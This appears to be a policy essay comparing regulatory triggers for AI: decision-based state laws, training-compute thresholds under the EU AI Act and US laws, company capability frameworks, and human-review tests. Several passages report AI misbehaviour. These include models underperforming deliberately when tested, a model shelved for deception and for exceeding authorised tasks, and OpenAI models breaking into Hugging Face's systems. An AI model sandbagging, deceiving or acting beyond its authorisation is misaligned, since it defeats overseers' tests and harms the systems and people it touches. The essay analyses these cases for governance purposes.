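Business groups think the remaining scope is too wide. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that Colorado sets no minimum size for the organisations it covers and includes nonprofits. California's rules cover only businesses that have roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handle data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. A landlord with six flats who buys screening software could therefore have duties in Colorado but not in California. The case for Colorado's choice is that a rejected tenant needs somewhere to live, however many flats the landlord owns.

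In the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks Colorado to exclude tools that only apply criteria set by people, such as a fixed cutoff. He argues that such tools exercise no discretion of their own. The ICO makes a similar exception in Britain. But the exclusion would be easy to exploit, since a landlord could replace a statistical model with a rule that rejects everyone with a credit score below 650. Some applicants might be worse off under that rule if the model had considered their savings.

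Crenshaw also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Weiser's office has replied that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding and doesn't define those words. He has a point, because a business could learn the detailed requirements only days before it has to meet them. That risk is a reason to start the duties later, not to cover fewer decisions.

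California's narrower draft also met opposition. The state's association of estate agents told the California Privacy Protection Agency that the audits and risk assessments could still cost tens of thousands of dollars per organisation, and that consumers would end up paying. The agency's estimate of a typical business's initial costs, $6,058 to $63,133, partly supports this. However, that estimate covers the whole package of rules, and shortening the list of significant decisions further would do little to reduce the largest part of the cost.

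## The case for counting training compute

A compute threshold can apply earlier than an effect test, which needs a decision about a person, or a use list, which needs a product with a purpose. If a company plans to train a large language model next spring, nobody yet knows whether customers will use it to rank job applicants, write poems or look for weaknesses in a power grid's software. But the company knows roughly how many calculations the training will take, because it has to book the chips.

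*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the best measure currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. The argument starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting data they haven't seen. Models that make fewer such errors tend to be better at practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails at work people rely on it for.

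An AI model's abilities don't always improve gradually. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored, since an answer that is nearly right gets no credit. Even so, it is better to start checking for an ability like breaking into computer networks before the jump happens.

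Counting training compute also has practical advantages. Because developers can estimate compute in advance, a law can require them to guard a model against theft from the first day of training. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check how much compute was used without seeing the model's design or data. The threshold also spares small developers, because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming optimistic 2024 prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. This protection weakens as chips improve, since the number of calculations a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years.

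### A trigger that ignores decisions

A compute threshold would miss almost everything covered so far. Fitting a credit-scoring formula with 100 factors to the records of ten million borrowers might take around 10^12 operations, one ten-trillionth of a 10^25 threshold.

Heim and Koessler don't see this as a defect, because they never meant compute to deal with unfair decisions. They say discrimination in hiring, education and public services depends on how people use AI, so the law should regulate those uses directly. They also want rules on copyright and privacy to apply to general-purpose models of any size. They think most requirements in a complete set of AI laws would have nothing to do with compute.

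Counting training compute is most useful where there is no decision to examine. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies can't assume the AI Act leaves out such models. This is open to dispute because the Act's duties generally fall on providers that place a model on the EU market. But an effect test would be even harder to apply to a model that nobody was using to make decisions about people.

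### Two ways to count

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its title and one author with the 2024 paper, compare two ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. If each chip has a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second and runs at 50% utilisation, the training compute is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP.

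The second method starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute |
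|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Smaller model, more text | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | About 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

For the first model, the calculation is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12. The second model is less than a sixth of the size but took more compute to train, because its developer used eleven times as much text. Llama 3.1 took almost four times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra work of processing long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25 for Llama, so the formula's estimate is only about 6% too low. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those.

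Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation, because it reveals less about how a company builds its models. They would still ask companies to report figures from both methods, since a large gap between them would be a reason to investigate. The European Commission lets providers choose a method and accepts an estimate they believe is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

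It is harder to agree on which calculations to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. They argued in 2024 that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later stages, which weakens the argument for leaving them out.

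The AI Act also counts the later stages, along with the compute used to generate artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It doesn't count safety tests, failed experiments, or artificial data that is publicly accessible. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training and 2 × 10^24 on generating practice problems that it keeps private. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which puts the model over the threshold. Publishing the problems would lower the total to 9 × 10^24 and put the model under the threshold without changing its abilities.

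### The thresholds in law

Four of the six thresholds below apply in December 2026.

| Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, Commission guidelines | Likely status as a general-purpose model, with duties on documentation, copyright and a summary of training data | Applies |
| One-third of the original model's compute, Commission guidelines | A company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties | Applies |
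| 10^25 FLOP, AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model | Applies |
| 10^26 FLOP, US Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 10^26 FLOP, California's SB 53 | Public reports on models and reports of serious incidents, plus a published safety framework for large companies | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
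| 10^26 FLOP, New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties for large companies | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

**The presumption at 10^25.** A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before the main training run begins, so it can be notified before there is a model to test. Providers that start below the threshold have to keep counting compute, because later training may take them over it.

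In exceptional cases, the provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't rely on its safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model still poses systemic risk when safeguards contain that risk.

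The European Commission can still designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. To do so, it uses the European Union's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), which include the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input and output it handles. This could catch a very capable model trained with relatively little compute, provided the Commission knows about it.

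Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a compute threshold works best if it identifies the ten to twenty most advanced models. The current threshold was always likely to cover more. Clark (2024) predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028.

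The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

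The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't specify how wide. The European Commission therefore treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, and a versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be.

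Many European companies adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that a company making a small modification should not be unduly burdened. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company generally becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, adds that the company's duties then cover only the modification. If the company can't find out how much compute the original model used, substitute thresholds apply, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

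Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP to adapt a model that took 10^23 to train. That is half the original compute, so under the one-third rule the company probably becomes a provider. If it uses the same amount to adapt Llama 3.1, that is about 0.1% of the original, and it probably doesn't. Yet Llama is much more capable, and modifications that use little compute can matter a great deal. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times. The one-third rule is a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but it is a poor guide to whether a modification has made a model more dangerous.

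President Biden's 2023 executive order set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP, with a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. No developer had officially reported a model above the main threshold by July 2024, so it was aimed at future models.

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same compute threshold. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish basic information when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's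 law, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

The revenue test protects small companies more directly than a compute test does, and it keeps working if compute becomes cheap. But revenue is an odd measure of a company's ability to pay for safety work. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but has no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models in California without having to publish a safety framework.

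### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that compute is a poor predictor of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based on the essay, contrasts compute with measures such as a baby's birth weight, which doctors have good evidence for linking to harm. Using compute to predict AI risk requires linking compute to capability and then capability to risk, and Hooker thinks both links are weak.

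On the first step, better data, better training methods and new designs can all make a model more capable without more compute. The primer's example is Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B despite having 8 billion parameters to Falcon's 180 billion. Comparing parameters alone exaggerates the gap in compute, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Falcon took roughly five times as much compute, although it has 22 times as many parameters. Llama's better performance with about a fifth of the compute is still good evidence for Hooker's view.

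A model's risk depends on things that compute doesn't measure, including what is in the training data, what the developer has done to make the model safe, and where people use it. A hospital that relies on a mediocre model for diagnosis may be taking a bigger risk than a novelist who uses an excellent one for dialogue. Cohere warns that a compute threshold could draw regulators' attention away from harms that are already happening. Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them, but that doesn't make its warning wrong.

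Heim and Koessler concede that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk", but think it is good enough for a first filter. They argue that crossing the threshold should lead to inexpensive duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. Whether the developer needs more expensive protections should then depend on the test results. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which a contaminant above a certain concentration leads to a fuller assessment rather than an immediate clean-up.

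This is a strong reply to the complaint about over-inclusion, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold loses some time on tests and can then drop the precautions. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. Since missing a dangerous model is worse than testing a harmless one, this is a reason to set the threshold low. Erben and colleagues recommend the opposite, although they rely on the Commission's power of designation to catch the exceptions.

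The reply also depends on the law using compute only as a filter to pick which models to test. The AI Act goes somewhat further, since providers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must reduce risks and protect the models against theft as well as run tests. Heim and Koessler think codes of practice can solve this by matching the precautions to the test results.

### Regulating the developer instead

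Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should regulate the developer rather than the model, and they propose a trigger based on a company's yearly spending on AI. Some of the most important safeguards already apply to a whole company. Good security protects all of a company's models, and an employee who wants to report a danger needs protection whichever model it concerns.

The proposal also avoids having to decide where one model ends and the next begins. Erben and colleagues, who support compute thresholds, admit that this is becoming harder as companies update models continually and build new ones from parts of old ones. Suppose a developer trains twelve models in a year, each with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and runs them together as a team of agents. None of them reaches 10^25 FLOP, though the total is nearly 10^26. A spending test would cover the developer however its models are counted.

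A spending test would be easy to check where a company publishes audited accounts, but the company would still have some choice over what it labels as AI research. The test also wouldn't take into account what the money is for. A carmaker that spends $2 billion a year on self-driving software would meet a $1 billion threshold without training anything that could help someone make a weapon. Lawmakers could exclude the carmaker by limiting the test to companies that also work on general-purpose models, but they would then need a way to identify those models, and the Commission currently does that by counting compute.

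## The case for testing what a model can do

Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B despite taking about a fifth of the compute to train, so a regulator who looked only at training compute would worry more about the less capable model. Defenders of capability thresholds would test both. They think safeguards should depend on whether a model can do what people fear, such as help someone make a weapon or break into a power company.

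*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) ranks three ways of estimating a model's capability. Training compute is the cheapest and crudest, general test scores come next, and tests for specific dangerous abilities are the most accurate and expensive. Toh and Jain want tests for dangerous abilities to count most in deciding which models need the strictest access controls. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them.

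### From a threat to a safeguard

A developer starts by describing a threat. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, who want to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Most would fail today because they lack the expertise.

The developer then decides how much help from a model would be too much. Anthropic's threshold is a model that can "significantly help" such people cause catastrophic damage. Applying this standard takes judgment, and the company concedes that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed the threshold.

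Testing usually begins with questions that are quick to administer, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. If the model does badly, the developer may be able to stop there. If it does well, the developer needs more realistic tests, such as a comparison of volunteers who use the model with volunteers who have only the internet.

The tests have to bring out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. Testers use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, give it suitable tools and let it try repeatedly, as an attacker could. If a model solves a difficult step in 10% of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A model may also deliberately underperform if it detects that it is being tested, which makes a poor score less reassuring.

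Finally, the developer compares the results with the threshold and applies the matching safeguards. For a weapons threat, these might be filters that block dangerous conversations and better protection against theft of the model. Such safeguards are much weaker if anyone can download the model. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 worth of computing.

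### Three company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework of this kind. The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The table gives one threshold from each framework.

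| Company | A model crosses the threshold if it can | What the threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | Conversation filters, tighter security, rewards for people who find ways around the filters |
| OpenAI | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human guidance | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
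| Google DeepMind | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm | Stronger security, and a written case before release that the risk is acceptable |

The table shows the higher of OpenAI's two capability thresholds, "Critical", which OpenAI defines as the ability to create unprecedented new routes to severe harm. The lower threshold, "High", is the ability to amplify existing routes.

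The companies disagree about which dangers belong in a framework. OpenAI deals with persuasion through other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. A model that was extremely good at manipulating people could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

They also differ in how firmly they commit to the safeguards. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

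The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is large for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably stop even well-funded attackers, but says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own.

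Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace. It does promise to delay its own work if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The argument is plausible, but it means the safeguards now depend partly on what competitors have, even though a model that crosses the threshold is just as dangerous whether or not a competitor has one too.

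### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied its stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for weapons, though it had not established that Opus 4 had done so. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model.

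In one of the tests, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model with its safeguards removed scored 63%. The groups were small, and a good plan is far from a working weapon, so the trial couldn't show that the model was over the threshold. But because the second group scored two and a half times as high, it would have been very hard to present the result as evidence that the model was safe.

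Participants who used Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released the same day, scored 42%. Anthropic concluded that this model didn't need the stricter protections. A compute threshold might also have separated the two models, but it couldn't have shown what the larger one added to a novice's plan.

The decision put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. That seems right when the risk is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, particularly since the filters targeted a narrow range of conversations and most customers would never notice them. The same burden would be harder to justify if the safeguard were a ban on release, because a company can almost never prove that a model has no dangerous ability.

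A correct decision about the threshold also doesn't guarantee that the safeguard works. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that for 11 months Anthropic's filters did not cover exchanges with contractors who were giving feedback on its models. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August 2026. No capability test would have found it, because the fault was in the company's systems rather than its judgement of the model.

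### Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 over Astra, an unreleased model. A few days of internal tests showed large advances in programming and cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused some work and slowed the model down, according to *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026).

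After more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, explains that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The company had begun taking precautions as soon as it could not rule the capability out, 25 days before it was sure.

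The process was weaker at setting the matching safeguard. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do when a model reached a Critical threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs. A company that chooses its safeguards after a model crosses the threshold knows more about the danger, but it also has a finished or nearly finished product to sell, which gives it a reason to decide that cheaper safeguards are enough.

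### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

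Twice the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. The threshold is therefore a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year, not 18-fold.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that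 the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it told investors in a stock-market filing that the company had met it, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

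Using a forecast makes sense here because research has already sped up by the time test scores show it. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on the company and the few outsiders it lets in.

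Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and an outside review of its risk reports. These commitments don't include halting releases. However, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

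### A model that failed on behaviour

OpenAI based its decision about a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped plans to release the model in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of company standards in those tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

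A capability test measures what a model can do when someone pushes it as hard as possible, while an alignment test measures what it tends to do when given ordinary work. An assistant that a bank asks to sort payslips can do serious harm without any rare skill if it also changes customers' account details without permission, and stronger filters against weapons questions wouldn't prevent that.

Capability thresholds alone would therefore have missed the reason for holding GPT-6.1 Astra back. Anthropic's policy partly covers this type of risk. One of its thresholds applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive systems and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Once a model meets it, Anthropic reports on the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. A company can't tell from a capability test alone whether a model meets this threshold, because that also depends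 on how much access people have given it.

### The European code and Annex XIII

In the European Union, this isn't entirely optional. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives providers of models with systemic risk a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

The code's safety and security chapter follows mostly the same steps as the company frameworks. A provider must write a framework, identify and analyse risks, decide whether they are acceptable, apply safeguards and report to the Commission's AI Office. Every provider must consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's own framework leaves out manipulation, but a signatory to this chapter must include it in its risk assessment.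 The signatory still decides where to set the threshold.

The chapter also covers who makes the decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. These assignments matter when test results are ambiguous, as they were for Claude Opus 4. If the manager responsible for the launch date is also the only person who decides whether "significantly help" describes the results, that manager will probably interpret the phrase as setting quite a high threshold.

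Annex XIII of the AI Act plays a different role. It contains the criteria the Commission uses when it designates a model below the compute threshold. Besides technical features such as the model's size, it lists three criteria:

- test results and other evidence of ability, such as how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the Union can use the model
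- its number of registered end users.

Only the first of these is about what the model can do. The other two could cover a fairly mediocre model because many people depend on it. That is reasonable if the worry is a fault that disrupts thousands of companies at once. It makes less sense if the worry is weapons, since a model with 50 users is dangerous enough if one of them is planning an attack.

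### American interventions without a published threshold

The United States government intervened in several releases in 2026 without first publishing a threshold (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

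On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

A government can have good reasons for acting this way. It may know from secret intelligence that someone is trying to misuse a model, and it can respond to a danger that no company framework covers. But a developer can't test its model against a threshold it hasn't seen, and customers who have built products on the model can't predict when they will lose access to it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the government treats two equally capable models alike. OpenAI's threshold for Astra was vague in places, but the public could at least compare the company's explanation with a definition OpenAI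 had published more than a year earlier.

### Late tests and unforeseen dangers

Critics object that a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test, and by then some of the danger may already exist. Someone could steal the model during training, or the model could do harm inside the company. A test scheduled for the week before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a model that OpenAI used only internally.

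Defenders reply that developers can test earlier and more often. They can examine unfinished versions during training and use compute to decide when to run the first test. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so that a model should trigger a warning before it reaches that level. This works if ability grows fairly steadily between tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If they did, a model could pass both the alert threshold and the critical level between two tests.

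Test results also become outdated after release because developers keep updating models and connecting them to new tools. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend automated monitoring, extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and conclusions that expire when their assumptions no longer hold. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, which would address the problem in the Hugging Face case better than another test before release. But such audits require far more access than most auditors have now, and Brundage and colleagues say the two highest of their four assurance levels aren't yet feasible.

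A harder objection to answer is that tests cover only dangers somebody has thought of. A laboratory that tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks won't discover that its model is unusually good at something else harmful, such as persuading lonely people to give away their savings. Defenders can point out that frameworks allow additions. OpenAI keeps a second list of possible dangers it is still studying, including models that deliberately underperform or copy themselves without permission, and the European code requires providers to look for risks beyond the four it names.

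This makes it more likely that someone will notice a new danger, but the developer still needs time to describe the threat, design a test and agree on a threshold. The model may already be on sale during that time. Monitoring how people use the model can shorten the delay if the developer runs it on its own computers and can change the safeguards quickly. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't add a safeguard to their copies.

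## Whether a human reviewer takes a decision out of scope

Compute and capability thresholds apply to a model regardless of what people later do with its output, but laws about decisions also have to specify whether safeguards apply when a person approves the result. Suppose an employer uses software to rank 400 job applicants, and a recruiter approves the top 20 for interviews. Under some laws, the employer owes the applicants no extra safeguards if the recruiter reviews the ranking carefully, while under others the recruiter's review makes no difference.

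### Five tests of the machine's role

The table runs from the narrowest wording to the widest.

| Law | What the software must do | A hiring tool that meets the test |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Make the decision "solely" by automated means | It emails rejections that nobody has looked at |
| UK GDPR | Make it with "no meaningful human involvement" | A recruiter approves every rejection without opening a CV |
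| California | "Replace or substantially replace" human decision-making | A manager approves scores without knowing what they mean |
| New York City | "Substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions | Its score counts for more than any other criterion |
| Colorado and the AI Act | "Materially influence" the decision | Its ranking affects which applicants the recruiter prefers |

The first three tests are similar enough that a recruiter who satisfied one would probably satisfy the others. The Article 29 Working Party said in 2017 that human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, and considers the relevant data. The UK has since put much the same idea into statute. Under California's rules, technology substantially replaces people when a business uses its output without human involvement.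 Review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

New York City's test is much broader than California's because software can meet it even when a person makes the final decision. Colorado's is broader still. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that an output materially influences a decision there if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, "such as by ranking". Clerical and incidental uses don't count.

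### One ranking tool under each law

Suppose two recruiters, Anna and Ben, use the same ranking tool, and each changes the tool's shortlist for 2 in every 100 vacancies. Anna approves the list in a minute without opening a CV. Ben reads all 400 applications and makes up his own mind, and he nearly always agrees with the tool.

Under the GDPR, Anna's decisions are solely automated because her approval is a formality, while Ben's probably aren't. After SCHUFA, the ranking can itself be a decision if the employer draws strongly on it, so Ben's employer would have to persuade a court that Ben doesn't. The court might not be persuaded if it saw only that he leaves 98 of every 100 shortlists unchanged.

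**United Kingdom.** The result is probably the same. The statute also requires an organisation to consider how far it reached the decision by profiling. This makes the case for Ben a little harder, because the tool ranks people by predicted performance.

**California.** Anna's employer has to provide the safeguards. Ben's doesn't, as long as he understands what the ranking means and can depart from it.

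Anna relies on the ranking alone, so New York City's law applies. Whether it applies to Ben's decision depends on how much weight his employer gives the ranking compared with Ben's own assessment.

Colorado's law almost certainly applies to Anna and probably to Ben. Ben's employer could argue that the ranking changed nothing because he read every CV, but that is hard to prove when his shortlist nearly always matches the software's.

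Under the AI Act, the tool is high-risk for both recruiters. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines list automated ranking tools as an example of high-risk recruitment software. This tool also profiles applicants, so its provider can't use the filter.

All five tests therefore cover Anna's employer. They differ only on Ben's, because they differ on whether real human review should count. In practice, the dispute is largely about how to prove that a review was real, since an employer with a recruiter like Anna has an incentive to claim that she works like Ben.

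### Why the European Commission doesn't count the reviewer

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission classifies a ranking tool by its intended purpose, whether or not a person reviews its rankings. It notes that the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight took a system out of the high-risk category, a provider could avoid the other requirements by meeting this one.

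The Commission does accept the reviewer's role as evidence of what the software is for. A provider can use it to show that the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already completed. Data Protection Report gives the example of software that writes job descriptions. The software can count as performing a narrow procedural task if a recruiter has already listed the tasks and qualifications, but not if it works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the job. The outcome depends on how much of the thinking the person has already done, so a promise that someone will check the draft doesn't change it.

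This position makes sense for software sold to hundreds of employers, but is harder to defend when an employer builds a ranking tool only for its own staff, because the employer can find out how they use it. Ben's employer would still have a high-risk system. The Commission could reply that Ben may leave and be replaced by someone busier.

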